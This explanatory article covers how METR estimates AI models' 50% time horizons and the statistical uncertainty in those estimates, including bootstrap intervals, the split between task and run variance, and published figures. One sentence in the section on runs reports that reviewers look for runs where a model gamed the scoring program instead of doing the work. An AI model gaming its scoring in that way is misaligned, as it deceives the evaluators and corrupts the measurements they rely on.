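# Statistical uncertainty in AI time horizon estimates

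## How a model's time horizon is estimated

The 50% time horizon measures an AI model's ability as a length of human working time. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. If a model has a horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR has published horizons for many of the leading models released since 2019, and its chart of horizon against release date shows roughly exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped bring about calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

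Each point on the chart is a statistical estimate, and often an imprecise one. When METR (2026) released its second task suite in January 2026, it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, or about 3 to 12 hours.

### The tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes in detail the original task suite, TH1.0, which had 170 tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human times from 1 minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied 7 open-ended problems in machine learning research, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote these because early models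 such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task longer than a minute, so their time horizons could not be estimated without very short tasks.

In one of the shortest tasks, a model has to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. In an eight-hour task, the model has to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task. METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

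Many of the tasks are similar to each other. In one HCAST family, the tasks are to make crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can make a 3-by-3 crossword has a better than average chance of making a 5-by-5 one. Kwa and colleagues therefore group the tasks into families. The 97 HCAST tasks fall into 46 families, and the 66 SWAA tasks into only five. The second suite, TH1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. METR released a third suite, TH2, in November 2026.

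### The human times

METR gets most of its human times by paying people to do the tasks. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals in software, machine learning and security with an average of about five years of experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI models, with their screens recorded. On HCAST tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. Kwa and colleagues used 558 of these attempts, of which 286 succeeded. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds.

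A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on a task are roughly log-normal (roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale) and because it predicts model performance better than the ordinary average does.

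METR leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation, partly because it would need far more attempts to work out how people's success depends on the time they spend, and partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the expertise, some seem to have got bored, and the pay scheme made it worthwhile to give up early and move on to an easier task. Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failures makes the human times too short, especially for long tasks.

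For RE-Bench, METR instead fixed the time at eight hours, told people to get the best score they could, and used the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours as the pass mark.

When a task has no usable human attempt, METR uses an estimate of how long it would take a person. It did this for 21 HCAST tasks in TH1.0. In TH1.1, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, the human time is an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. The share is far higher among the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The later calculation treats estimated and measured times the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that it assumes every human time is known exactly.

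These times also come from people without prior context on the task. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code on a few real issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A two-hour task in the suite is therefore closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do in that time.

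### The runs

To attempt a task, a language model needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it issue commands and passes the results back to it. METR tunes the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then starts several independent runs on each task in the suite, with a cap on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Kwa and colleagues made about 8 runs per task, and a March 2026 research note from METR also gives 8 as typical, but by August 2026 METR's web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gave 6. After the runs, reviewers look for any in which the model gamed the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary.

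METR counts every run as a success or a failure. When a task is scored on a continuous scale, METR sets the threshold for success at human level. For HCAST tasks, this is the target score the human testers had to reach, and for RE-Bench tasks, it is the pass mark described above. A run that gets most of the way to the threshold still counts as a failure.

### The success curve

For each model METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human time and a share of successful runs. The share tends to fall as the human time grows, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline:

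p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the task's human time. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates the slope β, which measures how fast success falls off as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon h. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the predicted success rate is σ(0) = 50% whatever the slope.

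With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Suppose a model has a horizon of h = 2 hours and β = 1. A 30-minute task is a quarter of the horizon, so p = 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. For a 2-hour task, p = 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. An 8-hour task is four times the horizon, so p = 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. On a plot of p against task length, the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, which here is 2 hours.

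The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For a success rate p it is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so in the example the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Changing the slope while holding h at 2 hours gives very different models:

| Slope β | Success at 30 minutes | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 30 minutes |
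| 2 | 94% | 50% | 6% | 1 hour |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which by this formula means slopes between about 0.8 and 1. At these slopes, a model's success rate declines gradually over a wide range of task lengths, with no sharp drop at the horizon.

To find h and β, METR looks for the pair of values that makes the observed results most probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum over all tasks of

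w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

where S is the share of the model's runs on the task that succeeded, p is the curve's prediction for that task, and w is a weight. METR does this for each model separately, so one model's results have no effect on another's horizon.

METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, which limits the influence of large families of similar tasks. A task with no siblings gets a weight of 1. In a family of 16, each task gets a weight of 1/4, so the family has a total weight of 4. Weighting all tasks equally would give that family 16 times the weight of the lone task, even though its tasks largely repeat one another. Weighting all families equally would give 16 crosswords no more weight than one, even though they provide a little more information. The square root is a compromise between these two methods.

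### What the horizon measures

The hours in a time horizon measure task difficulty by how long people take, and the calculation doesn't use the time the model takes. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. A model with a two-hour horizon may well finish its two-hour tasks in a fraction of that time.

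The 50% success rate is mostly an average over tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, rather than the chance of success on each task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

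Nguyen and Fithian treat the suite as a sample from a larger distribution of tasks. They formally define the horizon as the task length, measured by human completion time, at which the model's success rate is one half when averaged over all tasks of that length in the distribution. Fitting a logistic curve is one of several ways to estimate this horizon from the sample.

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to their human testers and estimated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying the testers for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues attribute the low figure largely to the incentive to quit early, and warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons.

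### Confidence intervals and doubling times

A different sample of tasks would have given a different horizon estimate, and a confidence interval is meant to show how much the estimate might vary. If METR built many new task suites in the same way and tested the same model on each, a sound procedure for computing 95% intervals would produce intervals that contain the true horizon about 95% of the time.

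METR has only one task suite, so it simulates new ones by resampling. For example, five draws with replacement from a suite of five tasks, A to E, might give A, A, C, E and E. A curve fitted to that set will cross 50% at a somewhat different task length. Repeating this process thousands of times gives thousands of horizons, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them can serve as the interval. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families first, then tasks, then runs.

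A doubling time summarises the horizons of many models. If horizons grow by a constant factor each year, their logarithms lie on a straight line when plotted against release date, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. For example, if horizons rise from 1 hour to 4 hours in 14 months, they have doubled twice, so the doubling time is 7 months. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. As a rough check, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. That is between 11 and 12 doublings in about six years, or one roughly every 190 days.

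METR uses release dates only in this last step, after it has estimated each model's horizon. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the exponential growth in the chart is therefore an empirical finding and not a result of how the success curves are fitted.

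## What theory says about tasks, runs and the width of the interval

Toxicologists faced the same estimation problem long before METR did. To find a poison's median lethal dose, they give groups of animals different doses, fit an S-shaped curve to the share that die against the logarithm of the dose, and find where the curve crosses 50%. If we replace dose with task length and death with failure, the median lethal dose becomes the 50% time horizon, and the formulas for its uncertainty carry over almost unchanged.

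### The variance of a fitted horizon

The simplest case has one run per task and no families, so every outcome is independent of the others. Let x stand for log t, the logarithm of a task's human time. The success curve becomes a straight line when p is converted to log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − x)

The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is the point where the line crosses zero. The horizon's uncertainty comes from errors in the line's height and slope.

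Each outcome adds information in proportion to p(1 − p), and W is the sum of p(1 − p) over all outcomes. If we weight each outcome by p(1 − p), the weighted mean of x is the centre of the informative tasks, and s² is the weighted variance of x. The estimated height of the line at this centre has a variance of about 1/W. The estimated slope has a variance of about 1/(Ws²), and the errors in the height and slope are uncorrelated.

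Let d be the distance from the centre to log h. An error in the height moves the crossing point by the error divided by β. An error in the slope tilts the line around the centre, which moves the crossing point by d/β times the error. Adding the two variances gives

Var(log h) ≈ (1 + d²/s²)/(β²W)

*Comparing lethal dose ratios using probit regression with arbitrary slopes* (Lei and Sun, 2018) uses a formula of the same form for the logarithm of a lethal dose. Its weights differ slightly because it fits a probit curve, which comes from the normal distribution, instead of a logistic one.

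The square root of this variance is the standard error of log h, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. On the original scale, the interval runs from the horizon divided by some factor to the horizon multiplied by the same factor. A standard error of 0.35, for example, gives a factor of 2.

W depends mostly on tasks near the horizon. With β = 1, a task exactly at the horizon adds 0.25 to W. A task four times longer or shorter adds 0.16, and one sixteen times longer or shorter adds 0.055. For a model with a two-hour horizon, a 30-second task adds only 0.004. Even if all 66 SWAA tasks took the full 30 seconds, they would together add about as much as a single two-hour task.

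A shallow slope widens the interval because a small error in the line's height moves the crossing point a long way. Halving β would double the standard error if W stayed the same, but in practice W grows, because success rates stay away from 0% and 100% over a wider range of task lengths. When tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, W is proportional to 1/β, so halving β raises the standard error by 41%.

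If 228 tasks, as many as in TH1.1, were spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 second to 20 hours, there would be about 14 tasks per doubling of length. For a model with β = 1 and a horizon well inside that range, W would be about 20 and d close to zero, so the standard error would be 0.22. The 95% interval would then extend by a factor of about 1.5 each way. Real suites have fewer long tasks than this, and their outcomes aren't independent.

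### Why the upper bound runs away

When a horizon is close to the longest task in the suite, nearly all the informative tasks are shorter than the horizon. METR then has to extend the line past most of its data to find where it crosses zero, and d is large.

Suppose the centre of the informative tasks is at 1 hour, where the model succeeds 80% of the time. The log-odds there are log 4, so with a slope of β the horizon is 4^(1/β) hours. An estimated slope of 1 gives a horizon of 4 hours, but the horizon is 2.5 hours if the true slope is 1.5 and 16 hours if it is 0.5. Equal errors in the slope therefore divide the horizon by 1.6 in one direction and multiply it by 4 in the other. A slope of 0.25 gives 256 hours, and the horizon goes to infinity as the slope approaches zero, so the upper bound of the interval becomes extremely large when the results can't rule out a very shallow slope.

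Tasks far from the horizon are the most useful for estimating the slope. With β = 1, the best ones are about 11 times longer or shorter than the horizon, where the model succeeds 8% or 92% of the time. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the longer ones would take a person about 130 hours. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, so the right-hand tail of the curve is "not meaningfully constrained", according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

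The slope then depends heavily on short tasks. METR tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, implying a slope of about 0.6. METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes and refitted the curve. The slope rose to about 0.9, and the 50% horizon fell by a quarter, to 9 hours, even though the change had only improved the model's results.

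The variance formula gives an interval that is symmetric on the log scale, so it misses this lopsidedness. Fieller's method, a standard way to get an interval for a ratio of two estimates, keeps every task length at which the log-odds could plausibly be zero. Measured from the centre of the informative tasks, its limits are

[d ± (1.96/β) × √((1 − g)/W + d²/(Ws²))]/(1 − g), where g = 1.96²/(β²Ws²)

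The quantity g measures how uncertain the slope is relative to its size. Dividing by 1 − g moves the whole interval away from the centre, towards longer tasks when the horizon is at the long end of the suite. As g approaches 1, the upper limit goes to infinity. Once g exceeds 1, the slope is no longer significantly different from zero, and Lei and Sun say the limits have no practical importance.

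The table applies Fieller's method to versions of the imaginary suite that end at different points, all with 14 tasks per doubling and β = 1. The second column compares W with its value for a suite with no upper limit on task length.

| Longest task in the suite | W | d²/s² | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times the horizon | 94% | 0.02 | horizon ÷ 1.6 | horizon × 1.6 |
| 4 times the horizon | 80% | 0.2 | horizon ÷ 1.6 | horizon × 2.0 |
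| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 1.4 | horizon ÷ 2.0 | horizon × 5.9 |
| A quarter of the horizon | 20% | 5.6 | horizon ÷ 4.1 | horizon × more than a trillion |

The lower limit changes slowly, because the model's successes on fairly long tasks are still good evidence against a short horizon. In the last row, g is 0.85 and the upper limit is no longer meaningful.

Doctors face the same difficulty when they estimate drug doses. *Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy* estimates the propofol dose that works for 95% of patients. The symmetric interval was 1.84 to 2.61 mg/kg, while Fieller's method gave 2.02 to 8.31 mg/kg, with g at 0.884. The researchers chose the symmetric interval as their main result, partly because 8.31 mg/kg is far above any clinically relevant dose. That is a sensible reason to disbelieve the upper limit, but it comes from medical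 knowledge, and the fitted curve alone couldn't rule out such a dose.

The weakest models have the opposite problem, a shortage of tasks shorter than their horizons. GPT-2's horizon is about two seconds, and almost all the informative tasks are longer than that, so the lower limit of its interval can fall far below the estimate. METR says the error bars would be very wide without the SWAA tasks.

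### Splitting the variance between tasks and runs

METR makes six to eight runs per task, and runs on the same task tend to have the same result. The mean success rate in a length bucket shows what this does to the uncertainty more simply than the whole curve. If the bucket has n tasks with r runs each, the variance of its mean success rate is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/r)/n

Here σ_b² is the variance of the true success probability p across tasks, and σ_w² is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs on the same task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this split for tests of language models, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derived it for AI agents.

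METR's figures for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours show how large the variances between and within tasks can be. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of these tasks, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its true success probabilities on the three groups are 100%, 0% and 50%, the mean is 50% and the variance between tasks is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.167. Results vary from run to run only on the mixed tasks, so the within-task variance is 0.25/3 = 0.083. With n tasks and r runs per task, the variance of the mean success rate is therefore (0.167 + 0.083/r)/n.

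| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error of the mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 9.5 points |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 9.1 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 | 6 | 240 | 6.7 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 4.6 points |

Running each task six times instead of once cuts the standard error by 15%, and no number of runs can cut it by more than 18%. Doubling the number of tasks cuts it by 29%. Forty tasks run once each therefore give a more precise estimate than twenty tasks run six times each, with a third as many runs in total.

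Setting the mixed third at 50% maximizes the estimated benefit of extra runs, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. If the success probabilities of the mixed tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, six runs would cut the standard error by only 10%. But some tasks in the other two thirds probably aren't certain successes or failures, so extra runs could help there too. A model with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed on all six runs about half the time.

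With so few tasks, even the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is doubtful. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, the paper offers a Bayesian method that gives each group its own success probability.

Measuring time horizons at high reliability levels takes far more tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length bucket. At a true success rate of 99%, 20 tasks with one run each would give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the 1% failure rate.

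### How consistent runs are in practice

The intraclass correlation, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), summarises the split. It is 1 if every run on a task has the same result, and 0 if all tasks have the same success probability. Compared with one run per task, unlimited runs can narrow an interval by at most one minus the square root of this correlation. In the GPT-5 example the correlation is 0.67, which gives the limit of 18%.

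*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per problem. On average, about 80% of problems had the same result on all five runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent always solved 10 of them and never solved 83. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 computer-use tasks five times. It fully completed 42 tasks every time and never fully completed 6.

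Other tests found much more variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, using the same 500 real software issues each time. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For one agent with a mean score of 34.4%, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, which accounts for about half the variance of a single-run score. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) did 64 runs per question on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. GPT-4o got only 6.6% of the hardest questions right, and its results varied a lot between runs.

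| Test | Intraclass correlation | Most that extra runs can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, computer use (*cua-speedrun*) | 0.93 | 4% |
| Programming problems, median model (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.74 | 14% |
| GPT-5, METR tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours | 0.67 | 18% |
| Small coding agent (*Contain, Conform, Compare*) | 0.66 | 19% |
| GPT-5, hardest GAIA questions (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.63 | 21% |
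| Agent with a 34.4% score, SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 0.5 | 29% |
| GPT-4o, hardest GAIA questions (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.30 | 45% |

These tests differ in difficulty and settings, so the correlations aren't strictly comparable. Still, in most of the tests, extra runs could narrow the interval by no more than about a fifth. METR's own data look similar. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. They would expect about 60% if the results depended only on the task's length and were otherwise independent.

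Mustahsan and colleagues show from the variance formula that, for a fixed total number of runs, it is best to use as many tasks as possible. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on the measured variances, which added questions first.

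METR can't simply add tasks, though, because it has to write each one and pay people to attempt it. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per task when tasks cost money too:

r = √((σ_w²/σ_b²) × (cost of a task/cost of a run))

In the GPT-5 example the first ratio is 0.5, so six runs per task is the best choice if a new task costs 72 times as much as a run. METR describes making tasks and timing people on them as very expensive, so six runs may well be a sensible use of its budget. Increasing the runs per task from six to eight would reduce the standard error by only about 1%.

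All of this assumes that the aim is to learn about tasks beyond those in the suite. If METR only wanted a model's success rate on its existing tasks, the between-task variance would drop out, and enough runs could make the error arbitrarily small. But Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon over a distribution of tasks, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that even perfect knowledge of the success probabilities on the chosen tasks leaves uncertainty about the others. METR also considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its horizons. When two models are compared on the same questions, however, much of the difference in difficulty cancels out, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation between runs is then usually larger than the remaining variation between questions.

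### Families and the design effect

Correlated outcomes carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The design effect is the factor by which correlation raises the variance of a mean. For groups of m outcomes with a correlation of ρ within each group, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of outcomes by the design effect gives the effective number of independent outcomes.

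The runs on one task are such a group. With six runs and a correlation of 0.67, the design effect is 4.3, so six runs give about as much information as 1.4 independent outcomes. Counting them as six would make W far too large and the interval about half as wide as it should be. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect on their programming problems. Pooling five runs per problem as if they were independent made the intervals too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for the median model. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

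Task families reduce the effective number of tasks in the same way. Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for groups of related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.9 times as large as the uncorrected one, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between versions of the same problem. On DROP, where several questions refer to the same passage, it was three times as large.

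Suppose a suite has 60 tasks in 12 families of five, and the correlation within families is also 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the effective number of independent tasks is about 27, and the standard error is 48% larger than it would be for 60 unrelated tasks. Adding 60 more tasks raises the effective number to only 32 if they belong to the same families, but to 55 if they form 12 new families of five. If METR added tasks only to the original 12 families, the effective number could never exceed 40.

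Unequal family sizes reduce the effective number of tasks further if every task has the same weight. METR's families have between 1 and 20 tasks. For example, a bucket might have one family of 16 tasks and four tasks without siblings, again with a correlation of 0.3 within the family. With equal weights, the 20 tasks are equivalent to only 4.3 independent ones, fewer than the five that METR would have if it kept one task per family. Giving each family the same weight raises the number to 5.8. METR's square-root weights, a compromise between the two, raise it to 6.7. The best possible weights, which depend on the correlation, would give 6.9.

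In the imaginary suite with 14 tasks per doubling, six runs per task multiply the information by 1.4 and the design effect for families divides it by 2.2, which leaves about 63% of the original W. For a model whose horizon is a sixteenth of the longest task, the 95% interval now runs from the horizon divided by 1.8 to the horizon times 1.9, close to the factor of about 2 each way that METR gives as typical of its past estimates. If the horizon equals the longest task, the interval runs from the horizon divided by 2.3 to the horizon times 21.

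## The hierarchical bootstrap and the intervals METR publishes

Unlike the variance formulas, the hierarchical bootstrap doesn't need values for the correlations between runs on a task or between tasks in a family. It resamples whole families, tasks and runs from the real results, so the resampled suites keep whatever correlations those results contain.

### The procedure

METR computes the interval separately for each model:

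1. Draw families at random with replacement, as many as the suite has. For TH1.1 this means 79 draws from 79 families. On average about 50 different families come up, some of them two or three times, and the other 29 don't come up at all.
2. For each family drawn, draw tasks from it with replacement, as many as it contains.
3. For each task drawn, draw from the model's runs on it with replacement, as many as the model made.
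4. Recompute the task weights.
5. Fit the success curve to the resampled results and record the horizon.
6. Repeat thousands of times, sort the horizons, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 draws, so about 250 of the resampled horizons lie beyond each end of a model's 95% interval. Reproducing METR's whole analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for these intervals. Using 10,000 draws for each of 30 models would require about that many.

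The ends of the interval depend slightly on the random bootstrap draws. METR has published three intervals for the same 289-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.0, with upper bounds of 1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes. The 5% spread probably comes from the draws alone.

### One draw from a toy suite

Suppose a suite has three families, and a model makes four runs on each task.

| Task | Human time | Successful runs | Weight |
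|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 minutes | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 15 minutes | 3 of 4 | 0.5 |
| A3 | 1 hour | 3 of 4 | 0.5 |
| A4 | 1 hour | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 1 hour | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |
| B2 | 4 hours | 2 of 4 | 0.71 |
| C1 | 16 hours | 1 of 4 | 1 |

A curve fitted to these results gives a horizon of 3.3 hours.

If the three families drawn are A, B and B, the resampled suite loses its only 16-hour task. Four draws from A might give A1 twice, A3 and A4. The first copy of B might give B1 and B2, and the second might give B2 twice. Redrawing the runs can't change the results for A1, because every run succeeded, but it can change the results for the other tasks.

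| Task drawn | Human time | Original runs | Redrawn runs | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 minutes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| A1 | 15 minutes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| A3 | 1 hour | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| A4 | 1 hour | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 1 hour | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 4 hours | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 4 hours | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 4 hours | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |

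In this example, the two copies of B count as one family of four tasks, so the weight of each B task falls from 0.71 to 0.5. The new curve has a horizon of 4.6 hours, longer than any task left in the suite. With the old weights, the horizon would have been 5.0 hours.

METR's code originally skipped the reweighting. The omission was one of the real issues that Kwa and colleagues used to compare contractors with maintainers. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed in all 15 of their attempts.

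A second draw might pick A once and C twice. The tasks from A might be A2 twice, A3 and A4, with the same success rates as before, and C1 might be drawn both times from C. If the model succeeds on one run of one copy of C1 and on no runs of the other, the horizon is 1.4 hours, which differs from the first draw's by a factor of three.

One draw in 27 contains C three times. Every task then takes 16 hours, so it's impossible to fit a curve. This practically never happens with 79 families, though a draw can still have too few long tasks.

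### What each level of resampling adds

Kwa and colleagues compared the effects of resampling tasks and runs on their forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon, but not on any single model's horizon. The effects for a single model can be estimated using the earlier example of 60 tasks in 12 families of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within families, six runs per task, and GPT-5's variances of 0.167 between tasks and 0.083 between runs.

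The last column converts the standard error of the mean success rate into an interval for the horizon. The conversion assumes that all 60 tasks are close to the horizon and that the slope is known to be 1, so real intervals would be wider.

| What the bootstrap redraws | Standard error of the mean success rate | Horizon interval, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only | 1.4 points | × 1.1 |
| Tasks only | 5.4 points | × 1.5 |
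| Tasks, then runs | 5.6 points | × 1.5 |
| Families only | 7.8 points | × 1.8 |
| Families, then tasks | 8.8 points | × 2.0 |
| Families, tasks, then runs | 8.9 points | × 2.0 |
| Correct value | 8.1 points | × 1.9 |

Redrawing only the runs estimates how far the horizon would move if METR tested the model again on the same tasks. In this example, it would move very little.

Redrawing tasks accounts for the uncertainty from which tasks METR happened to write. It also captures most of the run-to-run variation, because each task's observed success rate already reflects chance variation in its six runs. Redrawing the runs as well counts that variation twice, but the effect is small.

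Ignoring families would make the standard error about a third too small, because of the design effect. When the bootstrap draws a family, it draws five related tasks at once, and a family that is unusually easy or hard for the model can appear twice or not at all.

Redrawing tasks within each family overstates the variance for the same reason that redrawing runs does. A family's average already reflects the chance choice of its five tasks. For families of m tasks with a correlation of ρ, the extra draw adds about (1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m to the design effect, which here means adding 0.56 to 2.2. But resampling only 12 families slightly understates the variance between families, so the full procedure produces intervals about 10% too wide instead of 13%.

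METR has some direct evidence about runs. When it moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to the open-source framework Inspect, it retested five models on the TH1.0 tasks.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (95% interval) | Horizon with Inspect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 minutes (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (29–94) | 59 minutes (27–114) |
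| o3 | 94 minutes (49–171) | 78 minutes (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes (56–247) | 164 minutes (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (104–1,285) | 270 minutes (106–1,258) |

The new horizons all lie inside the old intervals. METR notes that these intervals overstate the variation between runs, because the bootstrap also resamples task families and tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them better, so some of the changes aren't run-to-run variation.

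The interval is itself an estimate. New runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks raised its estimated horizon by a third and the interval's upper bound by more than three quarters.

### The published intervals

METR published most of the intervals below in January 2026, when it released TH1.1. These intervals predate a March 2026 correction to the curve fitting that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview came after the correction.

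| Model | Suite and version | Horizon | 95% interval | Upper ÷ lower | Upper ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | TH1.0 | 5.4 min | 2.5–10.3 min | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | TH1.0 | 8.5 min | 4.0–16.1 min | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.0 | 56 min | 28–94 min | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | TH1.0 | 75 min | 38–132 min | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | TH1.0 | 86 min | 44–144 min | 3.3 | 1.7 |
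| o3 | TH1.0 | 94 min | 48–165 min | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4 | TH1.0 | 109 min | 48–235 min | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | TH1.0 | 114 min | 56–215 min | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | TH1.0 | 122 min | 59–252 min | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.0 | 138 min | 68–281 min | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1.0 | 173 min | 81–411 min | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min–20 h 25 min | 11.2 | 4.2 |
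| GPT-4 (March 2023) | TH1.1, January 2026 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | TH1.1, January 2026 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min | 4.7 | 2.1 |
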